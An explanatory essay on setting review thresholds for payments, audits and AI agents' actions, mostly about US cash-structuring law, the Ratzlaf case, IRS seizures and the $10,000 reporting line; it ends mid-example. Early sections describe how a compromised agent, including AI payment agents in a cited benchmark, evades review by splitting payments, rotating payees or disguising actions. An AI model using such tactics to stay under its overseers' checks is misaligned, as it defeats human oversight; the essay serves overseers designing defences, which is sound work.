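# Setting review thresholds when a compromised agent can stay beneath them

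## What a review threshold does, and what changes when the agent can respond to it

A review threshold, or cutoff, determines which actions a person checks. Every action gets a number, such as the amount of a payment or a score for how suspicious it looks. Actions above the threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest go through unchecked. Banks and online shops screen payments this way, auditors use cutoffs to choose which entries in a company's accounts to examine, and firms that run AI agents can apply similar cutoffs to their agents' actions.

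The overseer sets the rule, and the agent, which may be an employee, a firm or a program, acts under it. Most agents don't object to the rule and never think about it. The difficult case is a compromised agent, which the overseer trusts to act on its behalf but which pursues an aim the overseer would reject. If such an agent knows or can guess the threshold, it can often achieve its aim through actions that all stay below the threshold.

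### Why overseers use cutoffs

Reviewers can rarely check everything. Pix, the instant-payment system of Brazil's central bank, carried about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud control on that system. A bank using Pix may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night while an analyst reviews it, and the money goes out if nobody reviews it in time. Under one fixed rule in the simulation, 52% of alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. Scheduling the same analyst hours to match when alerts arrive cut this to 2%. A flagged action may therefore go unreviewed, so a threshold can only be judged alongside a review budget, which is the number of actions reviewers can check in a given period.

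Reviewing a small action can also cost more than the action is worth. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) found that the median payment AI agents make without human confirmation is $0.007. At $1 per human review, checking a payment of that size costs about 143 times its value.

When the review budget is limited, large actions are the obvious ones to review. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, allows auditors to select every item over a certain amount, or items that look suspicious or prone to error. Selecting the large items verifies a large share of the total money. But the standard forbids auditors to project the results onto the items they didn't select. A clean result above the threshold is no evidence about the items below it, and this limit matters much more when an agent can choose which side of the threshold its actions fall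 on.

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive a cutoff from costs, for a fraud system that Amazon runs on its orders. They compare the expected profit from passing an order with the expected profit from investigating it. Passing an order of value v earns a margin m·v if the customer is honest and loses d·v if the order is a fraud. Investigating costs c either way, plus f in lost goodwill if the customer is honest. The shop should pass the order when the probability of fraud is below

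s* = 1 − (d·v − c) / ((m + d)·v + f).

Suppose the margin is 10%, each fraud loses 90% of the price, an investigation costs $5 and lost goodwill costs $20 (illustrative numbers, not Amazon's). A $1,000 order then goes to an investigator once the probability of fraud passes about 12%. The threshold is 29% for a $100 order and 87% for a $10 order. An order under about $5.56 never goes to an investigator, however suspicious it looks.

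The formula relies on two important assumptions. The first is that investigators always recognise fraud, so a fraud that they review costs the shop only c. The second is that customers don't choose v and s with the cutoff in mind.

A test of this kind has a false alarm probability, α, which is the chance that it flags an agent who has done nothing wrong, and a non-detection probability, β, which is the chance that it misses an agent who has. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses this notation for arms-control inspectors, whose limited resources let them verify only part of what a state does. If the inspectors accept more false alarms, β falls. Lowering a review threshold usually reduces β too, but it also holds up more honest actions.

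### A firm with 10,000 payments a day

Suppose a firm makes 10,000 payments a day: 9,000 of $100, 800 of $1,000 and 200 of $10,000. Its reviewers can check 200 a day. If they review every payment above $5,000, they check the 200 large payments and have no capacity left for the rest.

This is a good rule for honest traffic. Those 200 payments are 2% of the day's payments but account for 54% of the money ($2 million of $3.7 million). Two hundred payments drawn at random would cover about 2% of the money on average.

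Suppose a clerk wants to steal $60,000, and assume for now that a reviewer who opens a stolen payment recognises it. If the clerk takes the money in one payment, it is the largest of the day and a reviewer opens it. If the clerk takes it in fifteen payments of $4,000, no reviewer opens any of them. So β is 0 for the single payment and 1 for the fifteen, and the clerk can choose between them while stealing the same amount under the same rule.

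We can describe such rules with a review schedule, π(x), the probability that an action of size x gets a review. A fixed cutoff is a schedule with a single jump, such as the firm's, which is 0 below $5,000 and 1 above it. Other schedules rise gradually with size, or give even the smallest payment some chance of review.

### When the data react to the rule

The firm would most likely have chosen $5,000 by looking at its records. Those records contain no payments between $1,000 and $10,000, so every cutoff in that gap selects the same 200 payments and looks equally good. But the choice matters a lot against the clerk, who needs about sixty payments to move $60,000 if the cutoff is just above $1,000 and only seven if it is $9,000. The firm could not have learned this from its records, because nobody in them was responding to the cutoff.

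Standard machine learning rests on the same assumption, that the process generating the data does not depend on which model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey what happens when it fails. Each possible model θ (here, each possible cutoff) then has its own data distribution D(θ). The usual remedy is to collect fresh data and refit. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge if the data shift only slightly when the model changes and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, it may not converge.

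When refitting does settle, the model looks optimal on the data its own use produced, but a better model may still exist. The firm could end up in this position if it reviews only payments above $5,000, finds no theft there and refits on the results. It would then have no reason to change the threshold or suspect a problem. The clerk adds only fifteen payments to ten thousand, which hardly changes the overall distribution.

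Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records from a Colombian census that gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100. Families at 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials. From 1998 onward, the distribution of scores has a sharp break exactly at 47, which grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously alike, 97% of them below the line. One municipality recorded some 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. A real change in poverty is unlikely to explain the break, because separate household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, show a smooth distribution throughout.

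The government revealed its formula. Secrecy probably helps, but agents who cannot see a rule still try to game it, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives an experimental estimate of how much disclosure worsens predictions, based on a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app predicted participants' characteristics, such as whether they were high earners, from how they used their phones, and participants earned money if the app put them in the rewarded group. When participants knew how the rule worked, standard models lost on average 23% of their predictive performance. Models that allowed in advance for how hard each behaviour was to fake lost about 8%.

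These participants were openly invited to game the app and had nothing to hide, so the percentages may not apply to embezzlers. The finding about which signals to trust seems more likely to apply. Participants could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, and simple averages more easily than complicated statistics such as the variability of their talk time. This suggests that the amount of a payment is close to the worst signal available, because the payer can set it without effort.

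### Shrinking, splitting, rerouting and disguising

A compromised agent that faces a threshold can shrink its action, split it, reroute it or disguise it.

If the clerk responds by shrinking the theft, taking $4,000 and then stopping, the firm keeps $56,000 that it would otherwise have lost. Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters who probe a system for weaknesses and then settle just under the decision line. They illustrate this behavior without counting how often it happens, but they take it seriously enough to give known frauds close to the line extra weight when the system updates.

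Splitting divides the same total into smaller pieces, as with the fifteen payments of $4,000. Splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting requirement is called structuring, and it is an offence in its own right under US law.

Rerouting sends the action somewhere the rule does not reach, such as another account, a colleague's login or a type of transaction with no limit. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models money launderers who watch which transfers the authorities freeze and infer the detection policy. They then split transactions, change the timing, switch routes and replace accounts. Ni and colleagues assumed this behaviour rather than observing it, but the assumption is reasonable.

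Disguise changes how the action looks. It can alter the formula's inputs, as in Colombia, where most of the false scores seem to have come from altered answers, with the final number then calculated correctly. It can also mislead the reviewer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary lists ways a state might hide missing nuclear material from inspectors, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another facility for the length of the inspection.

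A finance administrator at Yale's medical school could approve purchases below $10,000. According to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022), from at least 2013 she ordered computer hardware, had it shipped to a reseller and kept the proceeds. She both split the purchases into orders under $10,000 and described them on internal forms as equipment for particular medical studies. Yale lost about $40.5 million, which would take more than 4,000 orders of that size.

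Srivastava and Paul offer a rough comparison of these responses. They generated artificial payment sessions from real traffic statistics and set their detector to send at most about 10% of honest sessions to review. It caught 90% of payments that simply exceeded the agent's limit and 53% of cases in which the agent split a payment to stay under it. It caught none of the cases in which the agent rotated among payees, which is no better than chance, since it flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. The detector is the company's own, and with about 30 cases of each kind the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, but the gap between splitting payments and rotating payees is too large to be noise.

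### Which defence works

Much depends on whether a penalty can deter the agent. A deterrable agent refrains when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. Avenhaus gives the condition for the simplest case, with no false alarms. If the agent gains G when it escapes detection and loses P when it does not, it refrains when

β < P / (P + G).

If the penalty is four times the gain, the agent refrains when its chance of escape is below 80%. The overseer then needs only slightly more than a 20% chance of detection, and can leave most actions unreviewed. But some agents expect to be gone before anyone looks, or care more about their aim than about anything the overseer could take away. For them, P is close to zero, and so is the chance of escape below which they would refrain, so the threat of review does very little to deter them. Review then helps only when it catches the act, preferably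 before the damage is done.

A threshold's effectiveness also depends on whether harm can add up from small acts or needs one large one. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once (8 kg for plutonium), from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that reach the same total over an accounting period. Its glossary pairs abrupt diversion with an interim inventory, and protracted diversion with an evaluation of the whole period's material balance. If the harm needs one large act, such as selling the head office, a plain cutoff is mostly sufficient, because an agent that shrinks or splits the act can no longer cause the harm. If the harm adds up, the cutoff only limits the size of each act, so the overseer must either add related actions together before comparing them with the threshold (aggregation) or check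 some of the small ones.

All of this assumes that the reviewer would recognise the harm, which sometimes isn't true. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Srivastava and Paul included one such fraud in their benchmark as a control. In it, the seller takes the full price and delivers a cheaper grade of service, which leaves no trace in any of the data they model. Their detector flagged 4% of these cases, a smaller share than it flagged among honest sessions. The chance of catching an action of size x is π(x) multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises it, so when recognition is near zero, no choice of π makes much difference, and money is better spent on improving reviews than on adding more.

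In the payments example, the stolen amounts add up, the clerk risks losing a job and perhaps going to prison, and a reviewer who opens a stolen payment recognises it. Totalling the clerk's payments could therefore work, as could giving payments of $4,000 a modest chance of review. No cutoff would solve the problem if the clerk's forged invoices could satisfy any reviewer.

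## The law against structuring: making avoidance itself an offence

An overseer can leave a threshold where it is and punish people for avoiding it. The United States has done this with cash since 1986. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must send a currency transaction report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports for that year at 21.5 million. A customer can avoid being reported by bringing in less cash, and until 1986 no statute expressly prohibited this.

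### What the offence covers

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, prohibits anyone trying to evade a reporting requirement from causing a bank not to file a report, causing it to file one with false or missing facts, or structuring a transaction. Attempting to structure a transaction, or helping someone else do so, is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

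A Treasury regulation defines structuring, and FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the US bank regulators' examination manual, reproduces the definition. A person structures by making, or trying to make, one or more cash transactions for the purpose of evading the report. The transactions can be of any amount, by any method, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. A single deposit can therefore be structuring, and so can depositing $9,000 at each of two banks, although neither bank has anything to report. Almost any series of cash deposits meets every part of this definition except the purpose, so the purpose has to distinguish the crime from ordinary banking.

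Structuring is different from failing to report, because the duty to report lies with the bank. The Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) that the Treasury could have placed this duty on customers as well but chose not to. A customer who deposits $9,900 has not lied or failed to file a form. Structuring is also different from money laundering, a separate crime that Congress created in the same 1986 act. Laundering involves the proceeds of unlawful activity, but people can also structure lawful money, such as their wages, their savings or the takings of a shop.

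Someone who keeps deposits small for an unrelated reason commits no offence. While the bill was before Congress, a Senate committee gave the example of a person who turns $18,000 of cash into two $9,000 cashier's cheques at two banks. That person is liable if the purpose is to keep the banks from filing reports, but not if there is any other reason. In another of the committee's examples, someone who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 is not liable, because the whole sum would not have needed a report. FFIEC similarly advises bank staff to look into an account's history before concluding anything about a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday.

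### The man who took back $100 from each stack

FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes a case that tests the definition well. Over five months of 2007, the owner of a limousine business made about fifteen cash deposits totalling about $140,000. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900, and none reached $10,000. On one visit he handed the teller two stacks of $10,000 each, one for his own account and one for the business. When the teller began to prepare a report, he took $100 back from each stack, and he eventually deposited only $9,900. Prosecutors alleged no other crime. In 2009 a judge convicted him of structuring for that visit and acquitted him on another count.

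The visit involved one bank, one day and a deposit below the reporting threshold, all of which the definition of structuring covers. An attempt is an offence even if it could not have worked. The bank must add up a person's cash for the day, so it would still have owed a report if he had deposited both reduced stacks that day.

The evidence of his purpose is unusually strong because he took the money back in response to the form, and it is hard to think of another reason for doing so. If he had arrived with $9,900, the deposit would have been the same, but the judge would have had much less evidence of his purpose.

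FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* (2010) describes a similar outcome. Over several weeks, a man made transactions of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 at different branches. On one of those days, he held back some of his cash so that the branch would not file a report, then deposited it at another branch less than an hour later. The jury convicted him for that day and acquitted him on the count that covered several days.

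Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that a visible reaction to the rule persuades a court more easily than a pattern of amounts does. Other overseers could record such reactions too. A purchasing system that logs cancelled requests, for example, would show that an employee withdrew a $12,000 order when it went to a reviewer and then submitted two orders of $6,000.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

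Before 1986, prosecutors used general laws against concealing facts from the government to charge people who split up their cash. Some appeals courts accepted this, and one upheld such a charge against a defendant who had spent about $185,200 on some 21 cashier's cheques, using various names, some of them false. Other courts refused, in some cases because no law barred customers from splitting transactions. Congress passed section 5324 to close this gap, and eight years later the Supreme Court decided what a person must know to be guilty under it.

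In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he learned that banks had to report large cash transactions too. He bought eight cheques for $9,500 each, all from different banks, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two, but cancelled when staff told them this would require a report. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more. The government never claimed that he had obtained the money illegally.

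Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but he argued that he could be guilty only if he also knew that avoiding them was a crime. The penalty clause at the time applied to "a person willfully violating" the reporting laws. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful. The jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence.

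On 11 January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

The government replied that structuring is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it must have a bad purpose. Ginsburg disagreed. A shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks reports make a tax audit more likely. Someone else might avoid a report for fear that a record of the cash would attract burglars, or to hide the cash from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed out that people often arrange their affairs around thresholds lawfully. Many taxpayers, for instance, gave $10,000 on 31 December and the same again the next day to keep each year's gifts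 within the tax-free limit.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that ignorance of the law is not normally a defence and that a person who sets out to evade a report already acts wilfully. Such a person also knows the government is interested in large cash transactions, and so has fair warning. He thought tax was a poor comparison, because people may lawfully plan around the many categories and limits in tax law, whereas someone who evades a currency report deprives the government of all the information it was meant to provide. He predicted that the ruling would make prosecution difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer knowledge from conduct, as they did for other reporting offences.

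The ruling stood for eight months. According to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement in direct response, with effect from 23 September 1994. It gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which applies to anyone who violates the section. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew about the reporting requirement and intended to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

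### How strongly avoidance suggests guilt

Many people find structuring suspicious because the report has so little effect on an honest customer. The bank fills in a form, and usually nothing further happens. Someone who goes to eight banks to avoid the report presumably has a reason, and the most obvious one is a crime.

This argument infers an intention to avoid the report from small deposits, and then infers an underlying crime from that intention. A conviction under Section 5324 does not require the second inference, but an overseer who wants to find launderers still depends on both.

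Bayes' rule gives the strength of the combined inference. Let p be the share of depositors who launder money, and suppose that a bank flags everyone who deposits just below the line. With α and β as the false alarm and non-detection probabilities, the chance that a flagged depositor is a launderer is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

Suppose that 2% of depositors launder money, that half of them deposit just below the reporting threshold, and that 5% of honest depositors do so too. If a bank with 10,000 depositors flags everyone who deposits just below the threshold, it flags 100 of the 200 launderers and 490 of the 9,800 honest depositors. About 17% of the flagged depositors (100 of 590) are launderers.

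On these numbers, avoidance raises the probability that a depositor is dishonest from 2% to 17%. That could easily justify a closer look at the account, but not taking the money, because five out of six flagged depositors are honest.

The result depends heavily on how often honest people deposit just below the line. If only 1% do, about half of flagged depositors are launderers. If 20% do, which seems possible among shops and restaurants that bank several thousand dollars at a time, the share drops to 5%. The result also depends on launderers staying close to the line. If they move down to $6,000, where their deposits look like everyone else's, the flag no longer helps the bank find them.

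### What the inspector general found

The IRS, the federal tax agency, spent several years seizing money based on such patterns. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examines the results.

The auditors drew a stratified random sample of 306 cases from 431 closed investigations in which the IRS had seized assets through civil proceedings in fiscal years 2012 to 2014, with structuring as the main ground. The sample was almost twice as large as they needed because they expected grand jury secrecy to keep some files from them. They dropped five cases that did not belong and could not classify another 23, which left 278. In 252 of those (91%), the money came from a legal source. In the other 26, the auditors found an illegal source or some illegal activity besides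 structuring.

Investigators had established tax violations in 21 of the 252 legal-source cases. Altogether, 47 of the 278 cases, or 17%, involved some offence other than structuring. The match with the worked example is a coincidence, because its numbers are invented. In the remaining 231 cases, the owners forfeited $17.1 million with no evidence that they had done anything wrong besides structuring.

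The 91% figure describes the eligible cases well, since the auditors reviewed about 70% of them, but it may not hold for structurers in general. The auditors looked only at civil seizures in which structuring was the main ground. Investigators who could prove drug dealing or fraud would often have had better charges to bring, so the sample probably contains a smaller share of serious criminals than the whole population of structurers. The absence of evidence is also less informative than it may seem, because the IRS generally did not send these cases to its own tax examiners, and TIGTA thought many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance.

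In 166 of 229 interviews, the owner admitted deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000, and in 141 of those the owner also knew that larger amounts required some kind of form. So investigators who inferred avoidance from the pattern seem to have been right more often than not, although agents conducted most of these interviews without properly explaining what they were about. Investigators were right much less often when they inferred a further crime from the avoidance.

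Investigators also misjudged some owners. In 59 interviews, the owner did not know about any reporting form and so could not have intended to evade reporting. In 54, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could handle. The auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation in 43 of those cases. Investigators could have learned much of this by asking before the seizure, but 92% of the interviews took place after it.

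The documents behind the seizures, which the auditors could examine for 235 investigations, also contained warning signs. Most listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, but 29% also listed some above $10,000, which is unexpected from someone trying to avoid being reported.

The agencies also had a financial interest in easy cases. State, local and other federal agencies that took part in an investigation could receive up to 80% of what the owner forfeited. They received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases over fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, followed by a negotiated settlement. Only one of the 252 owners with legal money got a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed late. An overseer who can punish avoidance without proving harm may come to target the people who are easiest to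 punish. In these cases, they were mostly small businesses that handled a lot of cash.

### Restricting the seizures

In *Written Testimony of John D, Fort*, Fort (2018), as head of the IRS's criminal investigators, described a policy the agency adopted on 17 October 2014. The IRS would no longer seize money from a legal source solely because the owner had structured it, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Its prosecutors now generally need either a criminal charge or probable cause to link the money to some other unlawful activity.

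The IRS then invited past owners to ask for their money back. It received 208 petitions that it could decide itself and granted 174, returning about $9.9 million. Another 256 petitions concerned forfeitures that had gone through the courts, where the Justice Department had the final say. The IRS recommended relief in 194 of those. Cronan (2018), then acting head of the department's criminal division, reported in *Testimony of John P. Cronan* that it granted 41. The department returned $1.9 million and kept $22.2 million.

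Cronan explained that some of the unsuccessful petitioners had criminal convictions, had committed other crimes such as fraud or drug offences, or had kept structuring after the forfeiture. The department also works under regulations that presume the forfeiture was valid and do not treat a person who structured as innocent. Even so, the gap between 194 and 41 is very large for two agencies looking at the same petitions. If agencies with full case files disagree this much, a bank clerk looking at a list of deposits has little chance of telling who deserves punishment.

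Congress made the restriction on the IRS permanent in July 2019. Under section 5317 of the U.S. Code, the IRS may make a civil seizure for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. It must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days. An owner who asks for a hearing gets the money back unless a court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the link to another crime. Section 5324 had removed the need to connect structuring to another crime, and the 2019 law restores that need only for civil seizures by the IRS. Structuring legally obtained money is still a crime, and a court must order forfeiture of the property involved when it convicts someone of it.

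A bank that suspects a crime, including structuring, files a suspicious activity report, which is separate from the automatic report on large cash transactions. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) gives a total of 4.6 million suspicious activity reports for that year. About 1.3 million of them, or 29%, listed structuring among the suspected activities.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect unlawful activity. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* adds that Treasury under secretary John Hurley called the time and money spent reporting structuring by legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. Banks must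 still watch for structuring, however, and an employee who is unsure will probably keep filing, because an unnecessary report harms the bank less than a missed launderer.

### What the offence achieves, and against whom

Despite this record, there is a good case for the offence. Without it, the reporting rule would be nearly optional for anyone willing to make a few extra trips to the bank. Cronan argued that terrorists and international criminal groups often structure their transactions, which deprives the government of information it needs. He also argued that the need to prove intent protects innocent depositors. The seizure cases suggest that this protection is much stronger in a criminal trial than in a civil seizure that the owner never contests.

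Perhaps a better argument is that the offence helps investigators by making avoidance risky. The GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed law enforcement officials for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Most said that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behaviour because of it. Many added that this pushes criminals into conduct, such as structuring, that banks notice and report. A launderer must either deposit the cash openly and appear in a report, or split it up and risk a different one. Banning deliberate avoidance therefore gives investigators some information about activity below the cutoff, which the cutoff alone would not provide.

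About 12% of the investigations IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a bank's report. Suspicious activity reports started 89% of those and currency transaction reports 9%, according to FinCEN. Since banks file more than four currency reports for every suspicious activity report, a suspicious activity report was over forty times as likely as a currency report to start an investigation. These figures cover every kind of suspicious activity, though, and reports of structuring may lead to investigations more or less often than average.

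The offence should also deter some people, but probably those with the least to hide rather than those it was meant for. A customer who structures deposits avoids whatever financial loss or trouble the report would have caused. If structuring carries a 10% chance of a penalty equivalent to $50,000, the expected penalty is $5,000. That is enough to make a shop owner who merely dislikes paperwork deposit the cash openly, but not enough to stop a drug trafficker who could lose $500,000 if a report led to an investigation.

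This could be useful, because it would make the remaining structurers more likely to be criminals. In the earlier example, if the share of honest depositors who stay just below the line fell from 5% to 1%, the chance that a flagged depositor was a launderer would rise from 17% to about half. But honest people will only change their behaviour if they know that structuring is a crime. The Treasury proposed in 1988 that banks should tell their cash customers about the offence, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. After 1994 prosecutors no longer had to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. That made convictions easier, but many honest people still avoid the report without realising that they are breaking the law. A firm that forbids its staff to split payments would do well to tell them so clearly and often, because this prevents innocent splitting and makes the remaining cases more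 suspicious.

Suppose the firm with 10,000 payments a day does this. None of its honest payments is close to $4,000, so the clerk's fifteen would stand out to anyone who looked at a list of amounts. The firm could dismiss the clerk for splitting without proving the theft. But the clerk could instead make sixty payments of $1,000, which would be hard to pick out among 800 honest ones of the same size. The clerk could also spread the payments across several colleagues' logins, much as Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people, so that no one person appears to have split anything.

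The ban therefore works only if the firm notices the avoidance and traces it to someone with something to lose. A clerk who plans to be abroad by the end of the week can ignore the ban, and the $5,000 cutoff then protects the firm no better than it did before the ban.

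## How high to set the line: volume, attention and room for manipulation

An overseer can move the threshold instead of punishing avoidance. Lowering it makes a compromised agent work in smaller pieces and lets reviewers see more of its actions. But reviewers also receive many more honest actions, which cost money to process and take up attention. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash is a useful example because it has been in place for more than fifty years and Congress's auditors have counted what happens to the reports.

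### A line that inflation has lowered

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in a 1972 regulation. The Bank Secrecy Act named no figure and only called for reports that would be highly useful to investigators. The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. GAO estimates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, so by 2023 the threshold had fallen to about $1,400 in 1972 prices.

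Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, and better software for adding up a customer's transactions may explain some of the rest. If the threshold had risen with inflation, the number of reports would have been at least 90% lower in every year since 2014. Even a modest increase in the threshold would have a large effect, because many transactions are only slightly above it. A $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, to about 7.3 million.

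Inflation has also made reports harder to avoid. In 1972, someone with $100,000 in cash could have deposited it in ten visits without a report. In 2023, the same purchasing power was $728,800, which would take 73 visits to deposit.

### Who uses the reports

Investigators used FinCEN's online portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. This is a rough measure of use. It can overcount, because a user can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, and each one counts as opened. It can also undercount, because a user can read part of a report in the search results without opening it, and several agencies copy the data into their own systems. Counting most of those systems as well, GAO found that agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023.

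Banks object to the cost. FinCEN's estimates imply that a report costs about $3.40 to file. Some banks told GAO the true cost was between $10 and $81, because managers and compliance staff check the forms. If 5.4% of reports are ever opened, the filing cost per opened report is $63 on FinCEN's figures and between $185 and $1,500 on those banks' figures. Six of the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed suggested a minimum threshold between $15,000 and $30,000.

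Most investigators want to keep the line where it is. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to currency reports, and 60% replied. An estimated 76% thought a higher line would hurt their work, and 52% thought a lower one would help. These agencies don't pay for the filing, so their wish for more filing is unsurprising. An estimated 90% also said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of the currency reports, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

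Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove in structuring cases that a suspect knew about it. They may be right, since a new figure would take time to become well known.

GAO concluded that the Treasury could reduce the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the reporting threshold, without making the reports less valuable to investigators. The IRS's criminal investigators disagreed about raising the threshold, and GAO's own figures partly support them. Agencies opened about 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below, which is not a large difference. Because small reports are so numerous, a $20,000 threshold would have removed more than half of the reports that agencies opened. The low overall rate of use is a reason to collect fewer reports, but it doesn't show that those closest to the threshold are useless.

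The type of business predicts use better than the amount does. Agencies opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, but fewer than 3% of those from banks. They opened fewer than 2% of reports involving food shops, restaurants and petrol stations. This suggests that exempting well-established cash businesses would lose less information than doubling the threshold, and the IRS's investigators supported wider exemptions of this kind. But an exemption creates a new way to avoid reporting, since a launderer could buy a restaurant with a long banking history.

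### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress told the Treasury to review the $10,000 line and report by January 2022, but the Treasury had not done so by July 2024. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The department might also consider how long a bank has known the customer.

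Near the Mexican border, FinCEN has instead lowered the reporting threshold. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. A federal court temporarily blocked the order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025), and in September 2025 FinCEN issued a new one with a threshold of $1,000. FinCEN raised the threshold to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*.

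The latest version is FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026). It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico, and runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Larger transactions fall under the ordinary rule. Court injunctions still exempt some businesses in Texas. FinCEN evidently expects people to evade the $1,000 threshold too, because it encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be doing so. A customer could also avoid the order by driving to a county it doesn't cover.

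FinCEN also dropped a plan to lower a different threshold, the $3,000 above which financial institutions must collect, keep and pass on certain information about transfers. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve (2020) proposed cutting it to $250 for international transfers. Banking Dive reported that the agencies had information that criminals and terrorists were using smaller transfers. The American Bankers Association asked them to withdraw the plan, citing its cost, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020). The agencies withdrew it on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

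If the Treasury raises the national line, it will have a high threshold for most people and a low one for a type of business whose reports investigators use unusually often. That combination fits GAO's figures better than any single threshold.

### Too many reports

Unread reports waste money, and too many reports can make the useful ones harder to find. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this for suspicious activity reports, which banks file at their own discretion. In his model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank cannot pass on everything it knows, so the government sees only whether there is a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

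Suppose that 200 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, so that α and β are both 10%. The bank gets a bad signal on 1,160 transactions, of which 180 are laundering. It gets a good signal on the other 8,840, of which 20 are laundering.

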